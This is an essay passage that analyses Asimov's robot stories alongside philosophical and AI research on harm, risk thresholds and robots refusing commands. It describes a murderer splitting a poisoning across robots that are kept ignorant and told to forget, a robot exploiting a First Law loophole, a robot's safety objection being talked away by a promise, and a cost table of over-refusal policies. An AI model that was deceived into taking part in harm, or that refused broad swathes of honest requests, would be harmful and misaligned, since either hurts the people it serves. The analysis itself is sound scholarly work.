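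The rule about truth can leave the robot with no best option, because each option can rank below another. Suppose that "roughly equal" means within one point, and that silence counts as more truthful than lying. In another case, telling the truth does 7 points of harm, silence 6 and lying 5. The rule ranks telling the truth above silence and silence above lying, because the harms in each pair are within a point of each other. But it ranks lying above telling the truth, because lying does two points less harm.

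Calvin's final question raises a different problem because it involves two people. Suppose that hearing the solution from Herbie would harm Lanning by 3 units and Bogert by 6, while not hearing it would harm Lanning by 5 and Bogert by 4. The total harm is 9 either way. The rule about active harm then favours silence, whereas the rule about truth favours speaking, if silence counts as untruth. Neither rule clearly has priority, and if they cancel out, the robot can choose at random. Philosophers who deny that there are real dilemmas similarly hold that the duty in such cases is only to do one or the other.

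Under a strict ranking of the Laws, the Second Law also breaks ties under the First, though the story does not use this rule. Calvin has ordered Herbie to answer, so by this ranking he should. But the Second Law's English wording exempts robots from any order that conflicts with the First Law, as Calvin's does.

The tie depends on treating a point of Lanning's hurt as equal to a point of Bogert's. If a point of Lanning's has weight L and a point of Bogert's has weight B, speaking does 3L + 6B of harm and silence does 5L + 4B, so speaking does less harm exactly when B is smaller than L. Herbie should therefore speak if Bogert's vanity makes him rate every slight too highly, and keep quiet if Lanning is the one who exaggerates. The verdict depends entirely on how the two men's feelings are weighed against each other, and the First Law contains no rule for weighing them.

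Herbie could perhaps find that rate better than anyone, since he perceives both men's feelings directly. But he would also need a common scale for comparing hurt pride with a broken arm, a lost job or a death, and reading minds would not give him one. A robot would need the same scale to add up harms before hurting one person for the sake of many.

### What counts as harm

The numbers so far have measured how bad people feel. Most philosophers who define harm instead say that an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not done it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this definition into a formula. They cite Asimov's laws as an example of rules that rely on the concept of harm without defining it, and ask whether *allowing* harm means causing it by inaction or merely failing to help.

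Their formula compares what the agent did with a default action. If U(a) is how well off the person is after action a, and U(d) is how well off she would have been after the default d, then

harm(a) = expected value of max(0, U(d) − U(a))

The "max" ensures that only losses count, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive. But if the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without treatment.

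An agent can then subtract a penalty, λ times the expected harm, from the expected benefit to the person. With λ at zero, the agent rates the two treatments equally, and with any positive λ it prefers the first. A small λ gives something like the weighing reading of the First Law, and a very large one comes close to a strict ranking. Richens and colleagues tried this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

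To apply this formula, Herbie would need a causal model of Calvin that predicts how she would have felt if he had told her the truth. Telepathy would not be enough, because that reaction is not a thought in anyone's head.

Under this definition, Calvin's trap also leaves Herbie at least one permissible option, whichever default he uses, because the default action itself harms nobody. If silence is the default, speaking harms Bogert by 2 points (6 instead of 4) and silence does no harm. If speaking is the default, silence harms Lanning by 2 points and speaking does no harm. Calvin gets her dilemma by switching baselines mid-argument. She compares speaking with silence when she says that speaking hurts, then compares silence with speaking when she says that silence hurts. She also claims that both options hurt both men. That cannot be right if harm means being worse off on balance, since neither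 man can be worse off under each option than under the other.

Her argument does hold under a non-comparative definition of harm. Richens and colleagues quote one from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, under which causing someone pain or "mental or physical discomfort" is enough to harm them. Judging by his behavior, Herbie probably understands the word this way too.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a rival definition with a default *level of well-being* instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and if taking it rather than some alternative caused her to have a worse outcome. On this definition the dilemma can come back. If the default is that nobody's feelings get hurt, speaking harms Bogert and silence harms Lanning. But if the default allows for 5 points of hurt, as an ordinary part of working with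 other people, only speaking counts as harm and Herbie may stay silent.

So it matters a great deal which definition is right, and each group has a good objection to the other. Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. A doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient with a rare, severe allergy surely harms him, even though she did what she should have done. Richens and colleagues reply that the question in this case is about the medicine itself, so the right default is no treatment. This reply is reasonable, but it means choosing the default after deciding what the answer ought to be.

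Their own counterexample involves an officer who does not swim out to save a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so the soldier dies either way. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer's decision harms the soldier, because their test of causation allows some facts to be held fixed while the action changes, including the fact that the first sniper did not fire. The test allows this to handle cases such as a man who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him, where the heart attack clearly harms him although he would have died anyway. Asimov's robots seem to agree with Richens and colleagues about the officer, since the First Law gives them no duty when they know they cannot prevent a harm.

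Whether an action "strictly" harms someone also depends on which options were available. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision, injuring its driver, Bob. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If he is right, it strictly harmed him. Someone might make the same complaint on behalf of Lanning and Bogert if Herbie could have given them hints.

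Neither group has a general method for choosing the default. Both discuss a person who decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs, which normally isn't harm. Richens and colleagues point out that it would be harm if she worked in a golf shop and he had already paid, because she would then be obliged to hand them over. This is sensible, but it creates a problem for the First Law. If inaction is always the default, a robot that stands and watches someone drown has done no harm, and the inaction clause never applies. If the default is whatever the robot ought to do, the Law becomes circular, because the robot would have to know its duties to work out what counts as harm, and the First Law is supposed to specify those duties.

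Engineers can often avoid this by choosing a baseline that suits the task. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses a decision aid with the same expert working alone, so the aid does harm only where the expert would have been right without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also measures harm against a baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions directly, and counts a person as harmed if the action that is better on average turns out worse for that person. A household robot has no single task to suggest a baseline for everything it does.

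Comparing options two at a time can go wrong once there are three of them, as there are when Herbie can tell the truth, lie or stay silent. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with an imaginary case of tuberculosis. They rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure with no side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
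| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who started with no treatment and kept switching to the option less likely to harm the patient would move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are more likely to harm the patient than no treatment.

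A fixed default prevents this, because each option then has a single harm score and such scores cannot form a cycle. But someone still has to choose the default. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to drop the counterfactual comparison and rank treatments by expected utility alone. If utility is simply the outcome's rank, all three treatments score 3.5, and a robot built like those in *The Robots of Dawn* would pick one at random. But expected utility also cannot distinguish Richens and colleagues' two treatments, although one of them kills people who would have lived. The First Law has separate clauses for injuring people and for letting them come to harm, and a robot that considered only expected utility would ignore the difference.

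## "Little Lost Robot": small risks and harm through inaction

In Asimov's *Little Lost Robot* (1947), engineers build a few robots without the First Law's inaction clause. The robots work at Hyper Base, where physicists are developing an interstellar drive. Some of the work requires a man to stand briefly in a field of gamma rays too weak to hurt him. Each time, the nearest ordinary robot ran in to drag him out. The rescue succeeded and stopped the work if the field was very weak, but slightly stronger radiation destroyed the robot's brain before the robot reached him.

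The physicists told the robots that a man could safely stay in the field for half an hour, but the robots replied that he might forget and stay for an hour. Strict orders to keep out of the fields also failed, because the First Law outranks the Second. The base had had only two accidents, neither fatal, but it was losing expensive robots. The government therefore ordered a dozen NS-2 robots, or "Nestors", with a modified First Law that only forbids harming a human being. To keep this secret, the manufacturer leaves serial numbers off every NS-2, modified or not.

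One of the modified robots, Nestor 10, keeps pressing a young physicist named Gerald Black to repeat an experiment he has abandoned. Black, who is behind schedule and in a bad mood, swears at the robot and tells it, "Go lose yourself", meaning only that it should go away. Nestor 10 takes this literally. A cargo ship at the base is carrying sixty-two ordinary NS-2s, and when the staff next count them there are sixty-three. All sixty-three deny having worked at the base.

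Susan Calvin would like to destroy all sixty-three robots, but they cost thirty thousand dollars each, so she has to find Nestor 10. In her first test, a weight falls towards a man in a chair and a beam of force knocks it aside at the last moment. The ordinary robots have to jump up to save him, while Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue anybody, but all sixty-three jump, ten times in a row. For the second test, she tells the robots that deadly electric cables lie between them and the man. The ordinary robots should still run to save him, even though they would die, and Nestor 10 should stay in his seat. None of them moves, and the robots explain that they would have died on the way and saved no one. One of them had suggested this the night before, but they cannot remember which.

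The third test depends on Nestor 10's training at the base, where the physicists have taught him to tell one kind of radiation from another. An ordinary NS-2 can only detect that radiation is present. Calvin's colleague Bogert warns each robot that gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger and would kill it instantly, but the rays are really harmless infrared. When the weight falls towards Calvin, the ordinary robots sit still. Nestor 10 sees that the rays are harmless, forgets that the others can't see this, and starts forward as he expects them to. Calvin calls him over. He comes slowly, protesting that he must stay lost, and forces her to the floor before Black destroys him with a burst of real gamma rays.

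### Any chance of harm

The robots' rescues follow from a strict ranking of the Laws. If any chance of harm counts, and dragging a man out of the gamma field makes harm even slightly less likely, then the robot must drag him out, however important his work is. The inaction clause makes the problem much worse because a robot can't satisfy it by simply doing nothing. It has to look for people at risk, including men in gamma fields and presumably men on ladders.

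In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith shows how this happens in a formal model. Each outcome gets a pair of numbers. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). You compare the pairs in dictionary order, using the second numbers only when the first are equal. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, you multiply the score of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results.

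Now suppose that a friend has a headache and that driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a probability p of killing somebody. Driving scores (−p, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1). Since −p is below zero, staying at home is better however small p is, and it would still be better if a million friends had headaches. If the first number stands for harm under the First Law and the second for disobedience under the Second, the robot can never go to the pharmacy. (Staying at home carries no risk in this example. If it did, the headache would matter only if the two risks were exactly equal.)

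The robots in the story do not follow this model consistently. They act on a small chance that a man will lose track of time. But when Bogert tells them that gamma rays would kill them on the way to Calvin, they agree that trying would be useless, and one of them is "openly relieved". Bogert might be mistaken, or a robot might get far enough to push her clear, so a robot that counted every chance would have to run. Their answer also suggests that the base could have saved some of its robots by warning them that the stronger fields would destroy them before they reached anyone. The warning would not have helped in the weak fields, where the rescues worked.

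### A limit on acceptable risk

Letting the robot ignore risks below a cut-off would still allow small risks to add up. Suppose the robot may do anything with less than a 0.1% chance of harming someone, and its owner gives it 1,000 errands, each with an independent 0.05% chance of doing harm. Each errand is under the limit, but the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%, which is nearly four hundred times the limit. If the owner had combined all 1,000 errands into one order, the robot would probably have had to refuse.

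Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, made this objection to moral theories that contain absolute prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes their main example. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory lets you kill someone who is doing this deliberately but absolutely forbids killing someone who is doing it by accident. Suppose the theory permits a shooting if the risk of killing an innocent person is at most 10%, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. Considered separately, each skier may be shot. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 15%, so apparently you may not shoot both. If you could hit both with one bullet, the verdict might even depend on how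 many bullets you use.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extended the objection to any theory in which one kind of reason outweighs any quantity of another. The Three Laws are such a theory if their ranking is strict. Huemer argues that such a theory must count every risk, only harm that is certain, or only risks above some limit. Counting every risk leads to the robot that never goes to the pharmacy. Counting only certain harm makes the prohibition pointless, because hardly anything is certain, and a robot could fire into a crowd because the gun might jam. Setting a limit violates Huemer's principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", under which you may do both A and B if you may do each whether or not you do the other.

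Applying the limit to the total risk of everything the robot does would have odd results. A robot that had run two errands with a total risk just under 0.1% would have to refuse a third. Huemer objects to a total limit using the example of criminal trials. Even a court that convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit would exceed the limit over millions of trials. If each juror had to count only the risks he had taken himself, a juror who had once convicted a defendant whose guilt was in doubt would need stronger evidence the next time. Similarly, after its two errands the robot could not fetch a cup of tea, but a new robot from the same factory could, so its owner would keep replacing it without making anyone safer.

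Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend a limit on the risk imposed on each person. They base the prohibition on what an individual is entitled to object to, and no individual can object to a risk that falls on somebody else. If each of the 1,000 errands endangers a different stranger, nobody faces a risk above 0.05%, and the robot may run them all. This seems reasonable for a delivery robot. But a household robot endangers the same few people every day, so their risks add up as before.

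Huemer also makes that point, and he gives an example that is harder to answer, in which a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A risk limit of 10% per person forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of the city, because no inhabitant of the ten cities has more than a 10% chance of dying. A limit per person is therefore acceptable only if some other rule restricts the total harm.

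Huemer's own solution gives up the strict ranking. If a certain harm provides a reason of weight W against an action, a probability p of that harm provides a reason of weight p × W. This adds risk to the weighing reading of the Laws. Suppose the First Law has a weight of 10, as in the example of the flooded archive, and an extra half hour in the gamma field scores 0.5. If one man in a thousand forgets the time, the push to rescue him is 10 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.005. Even a casual order to stay out of the field has a push of 1.5, so the robot leaves him alone. The 1,000 errands are also no longer a paradox, because their expected harms add up to the same total however the owner groups them. A drawback of weighing is that the robot would still bruise the bystander at the archive when the order was urgent.

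In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes replacing ranked duties with the single purpose of realising human preferences. He calls the Third Law "strictly unnecessary" because a machine with that purpose already has a reason to stay in working order. One of the robots in the story gives much the same reason for not running into the cables, saying that if it survives, it might save somebody else some day.

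A robot built on Russell's principle would have to find out how much risk the man in the gamma field was willing to take to finish his experiment. The robots at Hyper Base did not need to know this, because what people want is not part of the First Law. They did have to predict whether he would forget the time, which is probably harder.

### Defences of the ranking

Other philosophers have tried to keep the ranking. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) do so with ordinary expected utility, in which each outcome has a single number and you choose the action with the highest average. They limit how much the less important goods can add up to. Suppose that killing someone scores −1,000, and that the first order a robot obeys is worth 50, the second 25, the third 12.5 and so on, so that the total never reaches 100. No number of orders can then justify a certain killing, but the robot can still take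 small risks. If obeying an order has a 0.05% chance of killing someone, that risk lowers the expected score by 0.5. The robot therefore obeys the seventh order, which is worth about 0.8, and refuses the eighth, which is worth about 0.4.

This avoids the paradox, but the robot refuses the eighth person who asks for help, even though his need is as great as the first person's. Martin Smith objects that the approach places different values on different people's wellbeing. If the numbers fell more slowly, the robot could run more errands, but it would still have to stop eventually as long as the total has a limit.

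In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), Tarsney tries to show that a limit on risk need not be arbitrary. His example is a man with tickets to a game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise ranks above any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one ranks below any ordinary disappointment. If the chance that he promised is 50%, painting gives him a 50% chance of the best result (a kept promise) and no chance of the worst. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Economists say that painting "stochastically dominates" the game, and Tarsney argues that it is irrational to choose a dominated option. If the chance is only 49%, neither option dominates the other, because the game has a 51% chance of being at least as good as a pleasant afternoon out, while painting has a 49% chance.

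So the limit in simple cases is 50%, without anyone having to choose it. But that is a very high limit. Tarsney concedes that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and he allows for stricter principles. A robot that needed only a 51% chance of not running somebody over would be dangerous, but a stricter limit would again need a justification.

He answers the two-skier problem by treating it as two choices, even if you make both with one bullet. This answer fails if one bullet through both skiers is the only way to stop either, because there is then only one choice. He accepts that you may therefore shoot both skiers together only if you could also have shot them separately, and calls this consequence "extremely counterintuitive".

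*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) proposes leaving very improbable outcomes out of the decision. Martin Smith shows that the result depends on how you divide up the outcomes. Suppose you hand your friend a random pill from a pile of ten million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers, and you may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million. The chance of handing over a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, so if you count the ten pills as ten outcomes, you may ignore them all. You may also ignore each of the painkillers in the same way, which leaves no outcomes to consider.

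Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are abnormal, in the sense that they would need a special explanation, rather than outcomes that are improbable. If a sober driver in a sound car kills somebody on a short trip, something must explain it, such as a sudden loss of consciousness. If you pick a pill at random from a pile that contains ten poisoned ones and get a poisoned one, no explanation is needed. Dividing an outcome into smaller parts does not make the parts any more abnormal, so it no longer gives the robot a reason to ignore the risk from the pills. On this view a robot could drive to the pharmacy but not hand out the pills. It could probably also leave the man in the gamma field, if losing track of time for an extra half hour is abnormal enough.

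In Smith's system, however, "X or Y" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. If the harm on each of 1,000 errands is abnormal enough to ignore, then so is the possibility that at least one errand causes harm, even though its probability is 39%. The robot's answers are consistent, because it may run any one errand and may also run all of them, but its rule no longer protects people from this large combined risk.

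### A First Law that only forbids

The engineers at Hyper Base avoided these questions about the gamma fields by removing the duty to rescue from the First Law, leaving only the prohibition on harming people. If standing still never counts as harming anyone, a robot can always obey that prohibition by standing still, so it never faces a dilemma. It has no duty to rescue either of two people in equal danger, and under this version of the law Herbie could have kept quiet.

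The loss of protection is just as easy to see, since a modified Nestor may watch a man die when it could easily save him. General Kallner, who runs the project, seems untroubled by this. He explains that the robots merely have no compulsion to protect people from "an extraneous agency such as gamma rays". Calvin is much more worried, and when Bogert demands one way in which a modified robot could harm a human being, she gives him this argument:

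1. A robot drops a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it is quick and strong enough to snatch the weight away in time. Since the man will come to no harm, the First Law allows this.
2. Once the weight has left the robot's fingers, the robot is no longer "the active medium". Gravity is.
3. The robot changes its mind and does nothing. The modified First Law allows it to do nothing.

The man dies, though the robot never broke the Law. Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination". Clarke takes the case more seriously, as evidence that building only part of the Laws into a robot is risky.

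The second step would excuse nearly every killing, since nearly all of them rely on some blind force after the killer has finished moving. A robot that pushed a man off a roof could say that gravity did the rest, but nobody would accept that it had not harmed him. Calvin's case differs because the robot expected to catch the weight when it let go. If it had planned from the start to let the weight fall, dropping it would have been an ordinary killing. A robot therefore cannot plan to use the loophole, and can use it only by changing its mind after letting go.

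Even then, the argument works only if we judge the robot's actions one moment at a time. Someone who throws a child into deep water, meaning to pull him out, and then chooses not to has surely drowned him. We judge the whole course of action, which began with the throw. Under the counterfactual definition of harm used by Richens and colleagues, whether the robot harms the man depends on when the comparison starts. Compared with never dropping the weight, dropping it and not catching it leaves the man much worse off. If the comparison starts when the weight is already in the air, and the default is to stand still, then standing still harms nobody.

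In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) argues that prohibitions apply mainly to intentional acts and that risk changes which act a person is performing. He rejects the idea that applying a prohibition requires multiplying the badness of an act by its probability. In one of his examples, a truck driver could take a short cut across farmland where children often play, hidden from him by the height of his cab. He may not take it to sell his wheat, but he should take it if he is carrying food to a famine during the harvest, when the children have to stay away.

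Tenenbaum does not discuss falling weights, but his approach suggests that a robot that drops a weight, sure it can catch it, is doing something like juggling. If it then decides not to catch the weight, it stops juggling and starts using the falling weight to kill a man. That is an intentional act even though the robot does not move. The case is much less clear if the robot is distracted and fails to catch the weight.

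If the prohibition on harm applies to the whole course of action, it can require the robot to act. Let d stand for "the robot drops the weight" and c for "the robot catches it". The robot harms the man exactly when d is true and c is false, so the First Law gives O(not (d and not c)). Before the drop, the robot can obey either by holding on to the weight or by dropping and catching it. After the drop, d is settled, and the robot can obey only by catching the weight. It then has the duty O(c), even though its First Law still lacks the inaction clause.

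A robot therefore cannot always obey the Law by standing still. If it has dropped two weights over two men and can catch only one, it will break the Law whatever it does. It could have avoided this by never dropping them, but under the full First Law it would be in the same position even if somebody else had dropped the weights.

The risk problem also returns, because the first step assumes that the robot knows it will catch the weight. If any chance of harm counts as harm, the robot is not allowed to let go, since its hand might slip or it might change its mind. Calvin's loophole therefore works only for a robot that tolerates some risk. The Nestors evidently do, since they could not otherwise work around people.

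Calvin's argument therefore fails against the modified First Law as most people understand "harm". It would succeed against a robot that checked each action only when it began, but Asimov doesn't say whether positronic brains work that way. The ending doesn't settle the matter, because Nestor 10 tries to attack Calvin with his own hands instead of using the loophole. She thinks that what was left of the First Law was still holding him back, despite Black's order and his own resentment of people. This is closer to weighing the Laws than to ranking them strictly, because under a strict ranking no order could have led him to knock her down.

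The engineers could have closed the loophole without bringing back the rescues by requiring a robot to prevent any harm that its own actions would otherwise cause. Such a robot would catch any weight it dropped and leave the physicists alone in their gamma fields. It could avoid dilemmas whenever it had a harmless option at the start. But it would do nothing if somebody else dropped the weight. To make it help then, the engineers would have to restore some duty to rescue. Two weights falling at once could then leave it with no permitted action, and the engineers would have to decide how much danger calls for a rescue, such as whether a man on a ladder is in enough. In the end, Kallner chooses protection, agreeing to destroy the remaining modified Nestors and manage with ordinary robots or, if necessary, with none.

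## "The Naked Sun": working out what an order is for

The loophole that worried Calvin works only with a robot that will let a man die. In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), a murderer gets much the same result from robots with the full First Law by making sure that none of them knows its actions will contribute to harm.

The novel takes place on Solaria, a planet with 20,000 human inhabitants and about 20,000 robots for each of them. Solarians live on huge estates, talk to each other by hologram and can hardly bear to be in the same room. After somebody beats the scientist Rikaine Delmarre to death, the government sends for the detective Elijah Baley, who again works with Daneel. Hannis Gruer, the head of security, swallows poison while talking to Baley by hologram, so Baley can only call on Gruer's robots to help. Later a boy shoots a poisoned arrow at Baley.

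The poisoner is a roboticist named Jothan Leebig, and Baley explains to him how somebody could have used robots to do it. The person could tell one robot to put a liquid into a glass of milk, assure it that the liquid is harmless and that the mixture will be poured away after a test of what the liquid does to milk, and then order it to forget the task. The person could then tell a second robot to serve the milk to a man. A single robot given both orders would have wanted to know what the liquid was. *The Laws Of Robotics* (Bartneck, 2021) quotes Baley's explanation that the arrow was handled in the same way: one robot poisoned it and another handed it to the boy, and neither knew about the poison.

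Baley concludes that the First Law, as everyone recites it, fails to mention what the robot knows. In his version, a robot may do nothing that, "to its knowledge", will harm a human being, and may not knowingly let one come to harm through inaction.

### What the robot knows

Let a stand for an action, h for harm to a human being, O(p) for "p is obligatory", and K(p) for "the robot knows that p". The usual First Law gives O(not a) whenever a leads to h, while Baley's version does so only when K(a leads to h).

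A robot can at least follow Baley's version of the Law, because it only has to check what is in its own brain. It might break the usual version without any sign that something was wrong. But under Baley's version, how well the Law protects people depends on how much the robots around them know, and a murderer can limit what those robots know.

Each robot in the milk case lacks only a little information. The first knows that the glass contains a liquid it can't identify, and the second knows that a man is about to drink from it. If they shared what they know, they would have good reason to stop, even though they still wouldn't know that the liquid is poison. The order to forget prevents them from sharing it. Leebig can also always find another robot that has heard nothing, because the planet has some 400 million of them.

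Baley's wording also leaves it unclear whether a robot ever has to find anything out. A robot that never asked what it was pouring would know less than one that asked, and would therefore have fewer duties. Failing to ask is a kind of inaction, but the inaction clause covers it only if the robot knows that its failure to ask will lead to harm, and a robot that knew that wouldn't need to ask.

Leebig's larger plans depend on the same gap. He is working on spaceships with positronic brains, which would not recognise that other ships usually carry people. Such a ship could destroy a whole fleet without breaking Baley's version of the Law. Leebig also arranged Delmarre's death. He instructed one of the Delmarres' robots to detach its arm and give it to Delmarre's wife, Gladia, during a quarrel, and she hit her husband with it.

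The robot that witnessed the killing suffered brain damage and broke down, even though it had done nothing wrong by Baley's version of the Law if it had not foreseen the blow. So Baley may have correctly described what stops a robot from acting, but not what damages it afterwards. Daneel fares better when he goes to arrest Leebig, who takes him for a human being and kills himself rather than face a visitor in person. Daneel broke the Law only if he knew that his arrival would have this effect, and he probably didn't.

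### Words, purposes and uses

To stop somebody like Leebig from using it, a robot has to work out what people will do with the result of its action. This is a separate problem from working out what the words of an order mean or what the speaker wants to achieve, and a robot can be good at one of these and very bad at another.

In "Risk", a 1955 story collected in *The Rest of the Robots*, an order fails because of the word "firmly". The scientists at Hyper Base have put a robot at the controls of their first hyperspace ship, because every animal that made the trip lost its higher brain functions. They order the robot to pull the control bar back firmly and hold it until the ship has passed through hyperspace twice. The ship does not move. Gerald Black, who told a robot to get lost in an earlier story, has to go aboard and find out why. He finds the robot still holding the bar and realises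 that the bar was designed for people. The robot is about ten times as strong, and has bent it just enough for the trigger to miss its contact.

Black calls this a failure of "the robot idea". Calvin blames the men who gave the order and says they should have told the robot to "apply a pull of fifty-five pounds". That would have worked only because somebody could have found the right number in advance. If the bar had been a little stiff that day, fifty-five pounds might not have moved it. A robot that knew what the bar was for could have pulled until the trigger was in place and then stopped, without needing a number.

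The men also repeated the word, presumably to stress how much the order mattered. In "Runaround", this kind of emphasis makes an order stronger, but the robot in "Risk" may have taken the repetition as a request to pull harder.

Calvin then explains why she sent a man to look for the fault. "Find out what's wrong", she says, is an order for a man and not for a robot, because a robot with an imprecise order can't correct its own mistakes. The words of the order are clear, but they don't describe the actions that would carry it out, so whoever receives it has to work backwards from the purpose, which is a ship that flies. (Some machines can now do this. Programmers routinely ask software agents to find out what is wrong with a program.) Speedy had a similar difficulty when nobody told him why the men needed selenium. The robots on Solaria have it too. They know how to tidy a room, but not that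 the purpose of tidying doesn't extend to a crime scene, so they clean up after Delmarre's murder and destroy the evidence.

Gruer's robots correctly understood their orders and what the orders were for. The one that served the drink knew that its master wanted a drink, but it also needed to know how somebody else planned to use the glass.

### How suspicious should a robot be?

A robot will rarely know that a request is part of a murder plan, but it can estimate the chance. Suppose robots receive a million requests to pour a liquid into a glass, and ten come from poisoners. Without any other information, the chance that a given request is part of a poisoning is 0.001%.

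Suppose that half of the poisoners tell the robot to forget what it did, but only one honest person in a thousand does. Then about 1,005 requests come with an order to forget, five of them from poisoners, so the chance that such a request comes from a poisoner rises to about 0.5%. Suppose also that the robot can check whether the glass will be served to someone. Every poisoner's glass will be, but only one in a hundred of the honest people's glasses will be, since the rest are for cleaning or experiments. If the two clues are independent, about fifteen requests have both, five of them from poisoners, and the chance rises to one in three.

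None of these figures amounts to knowledge, so on Baley's version the robot could pour the liquid even at one in three. A more sensible robot would compare costs. Say that refusing an honest request costs 1 and taking part in a poisoning costs 10,000. If p is the chance of a poisoning, the robot should refuse when

10,000 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is when p is above about 0.01%. At 0.5% it should therefore refuse, even though it would be almost certain that the person asking was honest.

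Here is how some simple policies would do over the million requests:

| When the robot refuses | Poisonings it takes part in | Honest requests it refuses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 0 | 100,000 |
| If told to forget | 5 | 1,000 | 51,000 |
| If told to forget and a person will drink it | 5 | 10 | 50,010 |
| If a person will drink it | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Always | 0 | 999,990 | 999,990 |

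Refusing whenever a person is going to drink from the glass does the least total harm. It stops every poisoning, but it also turns away a thousand honest people for each poisoner, including those who only want some lemon juice in their water. If a poisoning were less than about 2,000 times as bad as a refusal, it would be better to refuse only when both clues were present and to accept five poisonings. A robot that counted every chance of harm under the First Law would always refuse, which does about ten times as much total harm as never refusing.

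The policy with the best figures also requires the pouring robot to find out what another robot is about to do, which is what Leebig's method is supposed to prevent. The figures would not stay the same for long, either. Leebig is an expert on robots, and if he learned that they were suspicious of orders to forget, he would stop giving such orders. He could also split the job among five robots instead of two.

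The robots could be careful without refusing. The first could label the glass, or the second could mention that it doesn't know what is in the milk. Either would inconvenience an honest person very little.

### Robots that turn down commands

Engineers have built robots that decide whether to accept an order, though on simpler grounds. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check:

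1. Knowledge: does it know how to do this?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do it?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing it violate any principle?

All five conditions must hold, so their order doesn't affect whether the robot accepts a command, but it does affect which reason the robot gives for refusing. If a robot is told to rob a bank and doesn't know how, it will say so and won't mention that robbery is wrong.

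Briggs and Scheutz wrote the conditions about obligation and permissibility as rules of logic. When a person tells the robot to do something, the robot infers that the person wants it done. If that person is its supervisor, the robot is obligated to do it, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. The robot then adopts the goal unless it has permission *not* to pursue it, which it has whenever the goal is unsafe. A goal is unsafe if it could harm any agent.

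They tried this on a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a table. A person told it to walk forward. The robot accepted the command and began to carry it out, but its sonar detected the edge, the plan failed, and it replied that there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, the robot objected that this was unsafe and did not start, because it already believed there was no support ahead and could infer the danger. The person then said, "I will catch you", and the robot agreed to walk.

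Under the Three Laws as written, the robot should have walked off the table the first time, since the Second Law outranks the Third. In this system, "any agent" includes the robot, so possible harm to the robot is enough to cancel an order. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* instead describes the condition as covering "inadvertent or needless damage" to the robot. "Needless" presumably lets a robot sacrifice itself for a good enough reason, but the robot then has to work out what that reason is.

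The supervisor rule is also narrower than the Second Law, which requires a robot to obey any human being. The supervisor rule would have protected Gruer only if Leebig had no authority over the robots he used. The safety rule would not have protected Gruer, because the robot applies it to each command separately and considers only the effects of its own action. As far as the first robot knew, it was only mixing two harmless liquids.

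The conversation at the table also shows how easily a person can persuade the robot. Its rule about edges allows exceptions, and the person's promise to catch it counted as one. None of the published rules makes the robot check whether the promise is sincere. Accepting such a promise is reasonable between colleagues in a laboratory, but Leebig's method also begins with an assurance that everything will be fine.

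Briggs and Scheutz presented this as a proof of concept and wrote the rules about harm by hand. Briggs, Williams and colleagues still described such conversations as "rudimentary" in a later paper, *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*.

### Treating an instruction as evidence

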